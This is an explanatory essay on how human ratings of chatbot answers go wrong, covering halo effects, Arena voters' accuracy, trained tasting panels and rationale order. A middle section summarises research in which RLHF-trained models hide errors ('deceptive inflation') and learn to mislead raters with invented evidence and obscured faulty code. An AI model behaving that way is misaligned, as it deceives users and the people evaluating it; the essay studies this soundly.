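In many datasets, the same person rates several attributes of a response. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, people scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports how strongly each of the other scores correlated with helpfulness, both in this dataset and in the original HelpSteer.

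| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

A correlation of 0.943 means that a straight line predicting helpfulness from correctness would account for about 89% of the variation in helpfulness. Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness became more important because nearly all the newer responses were coherent. Coherence averaged 3.64 out of 4, so its correlation may be weaker because its scores varied little.

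HelpSteer2 also used at least three raters per response, while HelpSteer used one. The researchers and their vendor discarded about half of the HelpSteer2 annotations, including many that disagreed with others. Both changes would reduce random error and could raise the correlation even if people cared no more about correctness than before.

Raters who do their job well should also produce a strong correlation between correctness and helpfulness, because wrong answers usually help people less. The definitions overlap too, since the correctness scale covers completeness. To get the top score, a response must leave out nothing necessary and fully complete any task in the prompt. A response that answers half of a question should therefore lose points on both scales.

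The guidelines show raters how correctness and helpfulness scores can differ. In one example, the prompt asks whether a paragraph contains religious comments, yes or no. The response "No" gets 4 for both correctness and helpfulness, while a response that answers in a full sentence gets 4 for correctness but only 3 for helpfulness. The weak correlation with verbosity doesn't rule out a halo effect, because neither end of the verbosity scale is the good end, so a rater who loves a response has no obvious reason to call it more verbose.

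The published figures do suggest that something besides the quality of the responses connects the two ratings. In the final HelpSteer2 data, agreement between raters was about 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If we treat that as the reliability of a single rating, the reliability of an average of three ratings is:

`3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) ≈ 0.92`

Random errors weaken correlations. If each person's errors in rating correctness were unrelated to their errors in rating helpfulness, the correlation between the two average ratings should be no higher than about 0.92. The reported correlation is 0.943, so raters probably made some of the same errors on both scales. The 0.92 limit is rough because agreement is not exactly the same as reliability, and the researchers kept the ratings that agreed best.

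Even shared errors don't prove a halo effect. A rater who misses the leap-day mistake in response B will consider the response both correct and helpful. Both scores are then wrong for the same reason, but neither influenced the other.

The instructions for a later dataset link the ratings even more closely. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) told raters to take all the other attributes into account when scoring helpfulness, and to base the strength of their preference on the gap in helpfulness between the two responses. It also told them to penalize irrelevant detail under clarity and missing information under correctness, instead of treating length as good or bad in itself. A correlation between these ratings may therefore show only that raters followed the instructions.

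Ratings of different qualities don't always correlate this closely. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) examined human ratings from six kinds of text-generation task and found low or moderate correlations between most pairs of attributes. The highest was 0.76, between how interesting and how enjoyable a dialogue was. For image captions, the correlation between correctness and thoroughness was 0.41. People can evidently separate some qualities, at least under some definitions.

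One quality can depend on another even when the correlation between them is low. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) describes an analysis of summaries in which language quality and coverage of the source had almost no correlation, yet good language was necessary for high coverage scores. A badly garbled summary can't convey the main points, but good writing doesn't ensure that a summary includes them.

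*Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) reports that its four ratings of tutors were correlated. The paper says they weren't fully separate "either by definition or by perception," or because of both. Only a different study design could show which explanation is correct.

### How to tell a halo from a real connection

The most direct way to test for a halo effect is to change one attribute and ask raters about another that should stay the same. Suppose researchers make three versions of the answer about February and March. The first is correct and clearly laid out, the second has the same words in a messy layout, and the third has the clear layout but gives the wrong total.

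| Comparison and question | If only a real connection exists | If there is also a halo effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clear or messy layout: how correct is it? | No change | The messy version scores lower |
| Right or wrong total: how clear is the layout? | No change | The wrong version scores lower |
| Right or wrong total: how helpful is it? | The wrong version scores lower | The wrong version scores lower |

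Researchers can't use the last comparison to distinguish the explanations, because an error does make the answer less helpful. They also have to confirm that people notice the planted error. If people miss it, researchers can't infer anything about the halo effect from an unchanged clarity score. The edit must also leave the other attribute unchanged, which is easier with layout than with tone. Researchers could use pairs that differ only in formatting, like those already made to test AI judges, and ask people about accuracy instead of overall preference.

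Another method is to have a different group of raters score each attribute. If the correlation between correctness and clarity falls, some of the original correlation probably came from raters carrying an impression from one question to the next. Hosking and colleagues had a similar comparison between workers who marked errors and also gave overall scores, and people who rated only quality. The first group's overall scores were more closely related to almost every type of error. The researchers interpret this as priming, in which looking for particular errors made workers count them more heavily. An overall impression could also have influenced which errors they marked.

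Having separate groups rate each quality can't remove a halo effect that everyone shares. If an assertive tone makes most readers trust an answer, the people rating accuracy will give it higher scores even if they never rate its tone. Scores for tone and accuracy would then still be correlated, as may have happened with the 0.68 correlation between assertiveness and quality.

Researchers can also hide information that a rater doesn't need. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) collected ratings of naturalness and overall quality in separate tasks. The systems had to turn structured data into sentences, but people rating naturalness saw only the sentences, so they couldn't lower a rating for leaving out a fact. This works for grammar and style, but raters can't judge correctness without knowing what the prompt asked.

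A statistical model can help detect halo effects in existing ratings. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) accounts for the quality of each essay and the severity of each AI judge, then compares the pattern in the remaining differences with the pattern for trained human raters. If a judge's remaining differences for grammar and organization tend to rise and fall together, that may indicate a halo effect. Some of that connection could reflect a real relationship between the two qualities, so the comparison with human raters is useful, but they may have halo effects of their own.

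### What a single "better" button may absorb

A preference comparison usually offers even fewer scales than the sweetness experiment. Someone who notices that one response is warmer, another is more accurate and both are too long has to express all of this by choosing a winner. By analogy with Clark and Lawless, some votes may record a reaction that the voter had no other way to report. This is an inference from studies of taste and sound, which didn't test votes between language models.

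The analogy with dumping fits questions about a single quality better than it fits "Which response is better?" Using a sweetness scale to rate aroma is a mistake because sweetness doesn't include aroma. People dump in the same sense if they are asked "Which response is more accurate?" and vote for the warmer one because they can't reward warmth elsewhere. "Better" can reasonably include warmth, accuracy and length, so the mistake comes only if someone later treats the vote as a measure of accuracy alone.

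Researchers could test whether warmth raises accuracy votes through a halo effect or through dumping, in which people use the only question available to reward warmth. Two groups would see the same pairs of responses. One would judge only which response is more accurate, while the other would also judge which is warmer and which has the better layout. If warmth raises the accuracy votes mainly in the group with one question, dumping is a likely cause. If it raises them equally in both groups, a halo effect becomes more likely. Both responses in a pair would need the same factual content, so that the warmer one wasn't also more accurate.

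Adding questions about individual attributes to every preference comparison would create other problems. In a series of experiments on restaurants, rentals and other services, people gave disappointing experiences higher overall ratings when they could also rate specific aspects. They seemed reluctant to count the same fault twice, and their overall ratings became less predictive in the experiment that measured this. Asking for the overall choice first would avoid this, but that choice could then influence the answers about individual attributes. Having different people answer the two sets of questions avoids both problems but requires more raters.

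## Whether raters notice when an answer is wrong

Asking one group of raters only about accuracy helps only if they can tell which response is accurate. Votes can reflect only the correctness that raters perceive, so response B won't lose any votes for having the wrong number of days if nobody notices the error.

Whether a rater notices an error depends on what they know, how long they spend, what tools they have and how easily anyone could check the claim. Someone who remembers that 2028 is a leap year may catch the error in B at once, and anyone else could catch it in a minute with a calendar. A claim about why a treaty failed is harder to check, and even a historian might need days to assess it.

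Suppose one response is right and the other is wrong. The chance of a vote for the right one is then:

`P(vote for the right answer) = q + (1 − q) × g`

Here q is the chance that a voter notices the error, and g is the chance that a voter who misses it picks the right answer anyway. The formula assumes that everyone who notices the error votes against the answer containing it. This is slightly unrealistic, since some voters will forgive a wrong total if the steps are useful.

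| Voters who notice the error | How the others vote | Votes for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Evenly | 80% |
| 30% | Evenly | 65% |
| 30% | 80% choose the wrong answer | 44% |

In the last row, the wrong answer wins even though nearly a third of voters caught the error. This could happen when the wrong answer is longer, neater or more assertively worded than the right one.

### Training on what raters can see

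Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what happens when developers train on judgments like these. In their model, a rater sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses by the value that each outcome seems to have:

`P(choose A) = σ(β × (V_A − V_B))`

V is the value a rater expects an outcome to have, given what the rater can see, and β is how consistently the rater's choices follow those expectations. The curve is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model. Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything, so with unlimited comparisons it favors the behavior with the highest *perceived* value.

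In one example, an assistant is supposed to install two programs on a user's computer, and the rater reads a log. The assistant can install the second program normally, skip it, or try to install it with a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure.

Suppose, for illustration, that a working installation is worth 6, skipping it is worth 0, a failure that appears in the log is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −4 because the user will run into it later. Half of all attempts succeed. A rater who sees a silent log thinks there is a 25% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 75% chance that it skipped the program, so the rater values silence at −1 on average.

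| Behavior | True average value | Average value the rater perceives |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the second program | 0 | −1 |
| Install it and show any error | 2 | 2 |
| Install it and hide any error | 1 | 2.5 |

With these values, training would teach this assistant to hide errors unless raters believed that more than half of the logs reporting no errors hid a failure.

Suspicious raters can cause a different problem. In another of the paper's examples, a successful installation leaves nothing in the log unless the assistant adds a long printout, which the user would rather not read. The values are the same as before, except that the printout reduces a success from 6 to 5. Installing quietly is really worth 2, but it never looks best to raters, however much they trust a silent log. If they think a silent log means a successful installation only 10% of the time, installing with the printout has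 the highest perceived value, at 1.5. If they think the chance is above 25%, skipping the program looks best, because they give credit for work that the assistant never did.

Lang and colleagues call hiding errors "deceptive inflation," because it makes raters overestimate the result. They call the unnecessary printout "overjustification," because the assistant accepts a real cost to stop raters from underestimating it. They prove that if training settles on behavior that isn't truly the best, and the best behavior doesn't look best to raters, at least one of these problems must be present. The reason follows from how the quantities add up:

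`perceived value = true value + overestimation − underestimation`

Raters value the trained behavior more highly than the best behavior, but its true value is lower. That is possible only if they overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than they do the best behavior. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

A developer who knew what raters believed about the parts they couldn't see could correct for those beliefs. In four tests with simulated raters, Lang and colleagues found that a corrected method chose the best action three times, while ordinary RLHF never did. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the simulated feedback did not fully determine what the rater wanted. Real raters' beliefs would be harder to model because they differ from person to person.

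Unlike the log, response B is fully visible to the rater. But the rater doesn't see the calendar, and the same reasoning should apply if they assume that a careful-looking table has the right total.

### An experiment with time limits

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model with RLHF can make people worse at spotting its errors. They trained two small models this way and asked people to judge answers from before and after the training.

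In the reading task, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for the one it chose. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it and write tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

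The researchers ran the reading experiment with two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and the other to Arena votes. In the programming experiment, the model received a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
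|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved, so the extra approval went largely to wrong answers. In the first row, raters did worse than if they had guessed between the two options.

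Raters spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so lack of effort doesn't explain the results. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). In the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test a rater wrote.

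Later work casts doubt on how well this represents ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut each reading passage to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model during training. Using GPT-4o as a judge, they estimated that this made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models never saw the passage. Under these conditions, a model can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

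Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Arena votes, but with a newer language model, the full passages and room to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they removed most of the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, although the critics attribute the result entirely to it.

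The critics did not repeat the human study and reran only one of the three setups. The programming experiment had a milder version of the fault, with about 30% of the problem descriptions cut short. In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the programming result. The original researchers replied on the same page that they withheld the passage from one of the reward models because real raters don't have time to check long texts.

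The measurements of people are still valid. Raters with the source passage, a few minutes and a financial incentive accepted many wrong answers, and accepted more after the model had trained on a reward that could not detect correctness. That matches Lang and colleagues' prediction. But the experiment is weak evidence about how often well-run RLHF has this effect, especially with newer models.

### Votes on questions with one right answer

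Public voters compare two answers without having to check either one. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined how often these voters choose the correct answer in mathematics. The researchers used a language model to find 2,773 prompts with a definite answer among Arena votes from April to July 2025. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash then judged whether each response was correct, and the researchers kept the 2,143 pairs on which the two models agreed.

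When one response was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one 74% of the time. If voters who missed the error chose at random, the formula above implies that about 48% of voters noticed it. This is a rough estimate, because some of the other 26% may have voted for a tie, and those who missed the error may have favored the better-looking response. Filtering out the pairs on which the two AI judges disagreed may also have made voters look more accurate, since those pairs were probably harder than average.

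Voters made mistakes on complex formulas and on calculations that needed precision, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. Anyone can check a discount with a calculator, so some of these voters probably could have found the error but didn't take the time.

Only 23% of the pairs contained one right and one wrong answer. In 67% of pairs, both answers were right, but voters picked a winner in 56% of those. The sample therefore includes about 800 votes for one right answer over another, and about 365 for a right answer over a wrong one. Even if voters had caught every error, most of the votes that picked a winner would have depended on something other than correctness.

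Voters' rankings reflect accuracy to some extent. The model MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it had the fourth-highest accuracy.

### How far voters agree with experts

Most prompts have no answer key, so researchers more often compare voters' judgments with those of experts. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of Arena comparisons and check the facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per pair. Researchers have made similar comparisons for other arenas, including *VisionArena* (2024), for questions about images, and *BigCodeArena* (2025), where people judge programs by running them.

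| Study | Voters agreed with experts | Experts agreed with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | 72.8% to 83.1% | 79.4% to 89.8% |
| *VisionArena*, without ties | 72% | 77% |
| *Search Arena*, without ties | 68% | – |
| *BigCodeArena* | 80.4% and 86.0% | 83.2% |

Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between public voters and experts in their study to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. These lapses seem to have favored the weaker models. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was 6 to 13 points higher with the two experts, who checked the answers carefully, than with the public. Against Llama 2 13B, it won 81.2% of the public votes and 86.9% and 89.4% of the experts'. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, it won 76.3% of the public votes and 82.5% and 89.4% of the experts'.

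Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of accuracy. Experts can share a mistake, and on a matter of taste they may disagree with a voter without either being wrong. One of the BigCodeArena experts agreed with the voters slightly more often than with the other expert.

*SciArena* (2025) collected researchers' votes on answers to scientific questions. Three of the platform's authors reviewed 133 votes and considered 73.7% clearly reasonable, 17.3% acceptable but ambiguous, and 9.0% incorrect.

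Surge AI, which sells human-labeled data to AI developers, was much harsher and disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it reviewed. In one example, the winning response treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. Surge AI does not explain how it selected or judged the votes, and it has a commercial interest in discrediting unpaid voters. If its count includes ties, the 52% may also overstate how often voters were plainly wrong. In VisionArena, agreement between voters and experts fell from 72% to 56% when the researchers included ties.

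### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations let readers check an answer, but they can also make it look reliable to someone who never opens the links. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the only way to tell a sourced answer from one that just looks sourced is to check the citations, and that developers usually skip this expensive step when they collect preferences.

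*Search Arena* tested whether voters reward citations that support what a response claims. For about 800 conversations, a language model compared each claim with the web page cited for it. The researchers included the counts of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations in a Bradley–Terry model. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while contradicting ones had no significant effect.

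We would expect these nearly equal weights if voters noticed how many links a response had but seldom opened them. But as with length, the weights don't show what caused the votes, since a response with more citations may also contain more information. Some of the "irrelevant" pages covered related subjects, so the claims may still have been true.

The same study also found signs that voters reward better information. In ordinary Arena comparisons, the researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search against the same model without it, and turned off citations to keep them from influencing the vote. Overall, the version with search won 143 comparisons, lost 156 and tied 245. But voters favored it on requests to look up facts, a result unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.012). Its answers typically included more precise dates, names and figures. Voters may have recognized these as correct,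 or they may just have liked the detail.

### An audit of two million claims

In 2026, Arena began checking the facts in models' responses itself. It extracted over two million claims from about 170,000 pairs of responses and used AI agents to search the web and estimate the probability that each claim was true. Models' preference scores had only a weak positive correlation with their factuality scores, and most of the models that voters liked best fell relative to other models when Arena gave factuality more weight.

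About 87% of the claims in ordinary chats were true, and responses averaged five claims. If errors occurred independently, about half of five-claim responses would contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Errors probably cluster in answers to difficult questions, so the actual share may be lower, but voters who want to avoid false claims still have a lot to check.

The correlation could be weak even if voters notice errors. A model can score well on factuality by saying very little, and Arena notes that a refusal contains no false claims but tends to lose votes. The factuality score also averages over claims, so a wrong drug dose counts no more than a wrong film release date.

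### What helps raters notice

Voters are good at spotting obvious faults. *RSI Arena* sometimes paired an ordinary answer with an off-topic one as an attention check. Voters passed 100 of 102 checks in one round and 161 of 167 in another. Most of these voters evidently read the answers, so carelessness is not the only likely reason when they miss a factual error.

Prior knowledge also helps raters notice errors. Some people test models with questions they can already answer. Jung and colleagues, for example, found 205 versions of a prompt asking how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry." These voters can easily spot a wrong answer, but many people who need an answer are asking because they don't know it.

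More time and a search engine probably help too, as the experts' results in the study by Chiang and colleagues suggest. But those experts also differed from the public in knowledge and motivation, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed. Separating the effects would require giving random groups of voters more time, a search engine or both.

Even people who find the right reference may not follow it. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) examined the political statements that crowd workers misjudged most when checking facts. In many cases, workers had found a fact-checking website with the correct verdict but changed their answer to fit their own opinion. This problem may be less common with ordinary factual questions, since people usually have weaker feelings about them.

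Another approach is to have a language model help the rater, for example by writing a critique of the answer, generating test cases or arguing the other side in a debate. Wen and colleagues list these methods as possible remedies but note that researchers had tested few of them on subtle, misleading errors. A model trained on raters' approval might also learn to write persuasive but wrong criticisms.

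### Why better models are harder to judge

As models improve, obvious errors tend to disappear first. If raters notice 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones, and a newer model's errors are mostly subtle because it makes far fewer obvious ones, raters will notice a smaller share of its errors.

| Per 100 answers | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 20 | 1 |
| Subtle errors | 10 | 8 |
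| Errors that raters notice | 20 | 2.5 |
| Errors that raters miss | 10 | 6.5 |
| Share of errors noticed | 67% | 28% |

The newer model is better in every way that matters to its users, and they miss fewer errors in total. But raters now catch only about a quarter of its mistakes, so their votes are less reliable for identifying wrong answers.

Training on votes can speed up the shift toward errors that raters miss, because it penalizes only the errors they notice. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters often began by looking for common mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these. When a question is beyond any rater's expertise, almost nobody notices the errors, so raters vote based on whatever else makes one answer look better.

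Arena says it did the audit because people increasingly ask models about subjects they don't know themselves, and because models are increasingly better than people at checking facts. If these trends continue, having software check the claims will expose more errors than having more people vote.

### Tasks that software can check

Developers don't have to rely on raters to notice mistakes in some tasks, because a computer can check the result. It can compare a sum with the right answer, run a program against a set of tests or verify each step of a formal proof. A few lines of code can count the days from February 20 to March 5, 2028. For these tasks, developers can train models directly on correctness.

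For comparison, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness instead of a stand-in for human judgment. Accuracy improved, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

Raters have to check an answer thoroughly to notice that it is wrong. The programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each, but the main experiment based the model's reward on only the two easiest. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. A program the model wrote before training passed 58.3%, but its clearer layout made its mistake easy to find.

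Many requests can be only partly checked this way. About a quarter of the ordinary chat comparisons in Arena's audit contained no claim that a web search could verify. Even in Search Arena, only 19.3% of prompts asked the model to look up a fact, while most of the others asked for things like analysis, recommendations or explanations. Arena therefore offers an optional ranking that by default gives factuality a weight of 25% and human votes 75%.

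Even when tests can confirm that an answer works, people may have good reasons to prefer another. The experts in *BigCodeArena* disagreed mainly because two programs could both run successfully but handle inputs or error messages differently. Tests can show that both programs work, and a vote can then measure which one people would rather use.

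## What trained panels do differently from ordinary users

People also miss faults because nobody has taught them what to look for. Someone who has never learned to recognize rancid olive oil may assume the flavor is normal and enjoy it. Some food companies train panels to detect such flavors, and some AI developers train their labelers for similar reasons. Training can help raters notice things they would otherwise miss, but it can also teach them to care about things that ordinary users don't mind.

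### How food companies train a panel

Companies begin by screening volunteers. Lawless looks for people with normal senses and good verbal skills who cooperate well but aren't afraid to voice an opinion, and who can attend several times a week. Volunteers are tested on the kind of product they will later judge, with an extra flavor added to some samples. Ares and Varela cite an estimate that about 30% fail. Panelists don't need exceptional palates, and Nolden and colleagues advise against screening for "super-tasters." They also advise against using a company's own employees, although Lawless describes this as common.

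The panel then agrees on a vocabulary. In consensus training, panelists taste a wide range of products and suggest words for what they notice. The group removes words that are vague or redundant, express liking, or combine several sensations, as "creaminess" does. In ballot training, the panel leader supplies the words instead.

A panel that described text this way would have to drop much of the usual vocabulary. "Helpful" comes close to expressing liking. "Clear" combines several qualities, as "creaminess" does. It can refer to short sentences, defined terms or steps in a sensible order, and the panel would need a separate scale for each.

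Panelists learn each word from a reference sample, which may be a different food or a single chemical. They also practice rating intensity on scales with end labels such as "no sweetness" and "extremely strong sweetness." Some panels rate every taste and aroma on the same 15-point scale, on which a 2% sugar solution defines an intensity of 2.

Finally, the panel leader checks that each panelist gives a sample about the same score when they unknowingly taste it again, and that the panelists' scores fall within a certain range of one another's. The invented scores below, for the bitterness of two coffees, show two kinds of disagreement.

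| Panelist | Coffee X | Coffee Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| Second | 6 | 9 | +3 |
| Third | 7 | 4 | −3 |

The first two panelists use different parts of the scale but agree that Y is more bitter, and by how much. The standard analysis removes this difference by adjusting for each panelist's average score. It can't remove the third panelist's disagreement about which coffee is more bitter, so it counts that as error. The third panelist may be confusing bitterness with sourness and may need more practice with the reference samples.

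Agreement can also come from imitation. If a leader keeps correcting panelists until they give the leader's scores, they will agree even when the leader is wrong. Nolden and colleagues therefore tell companies to train for repeatability and self-consistency "rather than conformity." Panelists discuss samples freely during training but work alone during the real evaluations.

HelpSteer2, the dataset in which raters scored responses on five scales, comes fairly close to this method because its guidelines define the scales and give examples. But for one of the scales, helpfulness, raters judge the response rather than describe it. A descriptive panel comparing the two answers about February and March would record that B has more steps, more formatting and more advice that nobody asked for, without judging which answer was better.

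### How much of this untrained people can do

Ares and Varela argue that ordinary consumers can do much of this descriptive work. In one study they describe, most consumers couldn't use an intensity scale to show how vanilla milk desserts differed in texture. But the consumers' average scores separated the same desserts as a trained panel's did.

Ares and Varela also consider the usual comparison between trained panels and consumers unfair, because trained panelists get definitions, references and practice, while researchers often give consumers the same scales with hardly any instructions. A short introduction can improve consumers' performance considerably, and even trained panels improve most in the first few sessions. Ares and Varela recommend giving consumers easier tasks, such as ticking every word that applies to a product or sorting products into groups by similarity.

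This case depends heavily on averaging, so it is harder to apply to language models. A food company can collect a hundred ratings of one dessert, but preference datasets usually have between one and five raters per pair, so averaging removes less of their individual error. Untrained raters might describe a model's typical style quite accurately from thousands of responses and still be unreliable about any one of them.

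The evidence that training sharpens the senses is mixed. Ares and Varela list eight studies in which it improved people's ability to tell products apart and three in which it had no effect. Other studies found that trained and untrained people could detect equally faint smells. The advantage of training is clearest for the products that panelists trained with. Ares and Varela cite research by Chollet and colleagues showing that trained assessors do no better than consumers at telling unfamiliar products apart. The assessors seem to learn the features that distinguish the training samples, which may be of little use with other products.

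If the same is true of text, a labeler who has learned to find mistakes in news summaries may have no advantage with legal advice or computer code. A labeler trained on the errors of older models may also look for the wrong things in newer models' responses. Both are inferences from tasting, and reading may not work the same way. Some skills, such as checking a claim against its source, probably transfer better than sensitivity to a particular flavor.

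Ares and Varela also argue that a panel is not a neutral instrument. To score a product, panelists have to sense it, form and remember an impression of its strength, and convert that impression into a number. The other samples, the instructions and the setting can influence each step.

The panel's procedures can even remove what matters to consumers. Ares and Varela give the example of two espressos made from the same coffee with different amounts of foam. A panel trained to judge each attribute separately may find them equally bitter, while consumers find one far too bitter because the foam changes how the coffee feels in the mouth. A laboratory may also pour all the coffee into a thermos to keep the samples uniform, which destroys the foam. Similarly, a panel given two chatbot answers without their formatting could describe the wording accurately but miss the table that led most users to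 vote as they did.

Panels may also stop rating an attribute because it is equally strong in every product, even if consumers would reject a product without it. For example, a panel comparing today's chatbots might stop rating grammatical correctness.

Ares and Varela still prefer trained panels for some work. Quality control requires people who can detect small defects in batch after batch, and consumers sometimes miss defects or even prefer the defective product. Trained panels also do better when samples differ only subtly. But Ares and Varela warn that many "trained" panels in industry are made up of busy employees who have had little training and often miss sessions. Similarly, we learn little from hearing that a group of labelers are experts unless the researchers report how well they performed.

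### What happens to liking when people analyze it

Trained panelists should not report how much they like a product. Similarly, consumers should not be asked to analyze a product before they say how much they like it, because the analysis can change their liking.

In the best-known study, *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students taste five strawberry jams that trained experts had already rated. Before rating the jams, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the others wrote about why they had chosen their major. The correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.55 for the students who wrote about their majors and 0.11 for those who analyzed the jams, according to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*.

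Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people don't fully know why they like a jam. When they have to give reasons, they mention qualities that are easy to put into words, such as chunkiness, and then give those qualities too much weight.

In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some gave reasons for their preferences, while others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion (here, earlier students' evaluations) than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that rating many attributes, unlike giving reasons, makes people's judgments more moderate, so the options seem more alike.

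Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* that a student who prefers a different jam from the experts hasn't made a mistake, so they looked at people's later satisfaction instead. They asked 43 female students to rate five posters. Half of the students first wrote down what they liked or disliked about each poster. Every student then took a poster home.

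| | Did not analyze the posters | Analyzed the posters |
|---|---|---|
| Average liking for two art posters (out of 9) | 7.05 | 6.05 |
| Average liking for three humorous posters (out of 9) | 3.88 | 5.46 |
| Students who took an art poster | 20 of 21 | 14 of 22 |

The researchers phoned the students an average of 25 days later to ask whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up and how much they liked it. The students who had analyzed the posters were less satisfied with their choices, even though both groups had given high ratings to the posters they were about to choose. Wilson and colleagues think that giving reasons changed the students' preferences temporarily, and that their original tastes then returned.

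The study is small, and only eight of the students who analyzed the posters chose a humorous one. Students who analyzed the posters but still took an art poster also reported being less satisfied, on average, than the other group, so switching to a humorous poster can't fully explain the lower satisfaction.

The MIT Press Reader article raises other doubts about the jam study. Most of the students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have forgotten or mixed up the flavors. In an early version, five students gave their reasons right after tasting each jam, and their ratings agreed more closely with the experts', though five people are too few to settle the matter. Students may also have adjusted their ratings to seem consistent with what they had just written.

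Analysis can also make preferences less stable. *The Devil Is in the Deliberation* (Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, 2009) reports five experiments in which deliberation reduced the consistency of people's preferences. Dijksterhuis has also argued that people choose better after being distracted than after thinking, but the MIT Press Reader article describes a study of almost 400 people that found no such benefit. That study tested a different claim, but its result is a reason to want the five experiments repeated independently.

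### Rationales and rubrics before a vote

Many projects ask raters to write a rationale or complete a rubric along with their vote. If the jam and poster results carry over to text, it matters whether raters do this before or after choosing. Raters who have to explain their choice first may give more weight to qualities that are easy to name, such as the number of examples or the use of headings, and less to qualities that are harder to describe, such as how well an answer addresses what the user was worried about. Completing a long rubric could also make two responses seem more alike and produce more ties.

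Rationales that raters write after voting don't affect the vote, but they may not explain it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. A rationale is therefore better evidence of what a rater considers a good reason than of what caused the vote.

The jam study is a poor guide to questions of fact, however, because tasters can't discover by analyzing a jam that their first impression was false. A rater who has to write down the number of days left in February before voting on responses A and B will probably discover that B is wrong. The analysis changes the vote by giving the rater relevant information, and developers should want that change if they want votes to reflect accuracy.

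Whether raters should vote before or after examining the responses in detail depends on what the developer wants to learn. If the developer wants to know which response people like, raters should vote first and give any reasons afterward. If the developer wants to know whether a response contains particular faults, raters should be asked to look for those faults, and an overall vote may not be needed. When one vote is supposed to measure both, any order favors one of them, which is another reason to give the two tasks to different raters.

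A developer could test the effect of order by randomly assigning raters to vote only, to vote and then give reasons, or to give reasons and then vote. If the group that gave reasons first chose different winners on matters of taste, that would be evidence of the jam effect. If that group chose correct answers more often on questions of fact, requiring reasons would have a clear benefit.

Food companies sometimes use just-about-right scales to get practical advice from consumers without asking for a full description. Consumers say whether a product has too little of some quality, too much, or about the right amount. The analyst then compares how much the people in each category like the product. Suppose 60 of 100 chatbot users find an answer's length about right and rate their liking of the answer 7.5 on average, while 30 find it too long and rate their liking 6.0 on average. The 1.5-point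 difference suggests that the length may make the answer less appealing, at least to those 30 users.

People can disagree about whether the same answer is too long, so these scales don't measure length itself. Users who dislike an answer for other reasons may also be quicker to call it too long. But ordinary users can at least answer the question, and it lets them say that a longer answer isn't always better.

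### The grader's verdict on a cheese

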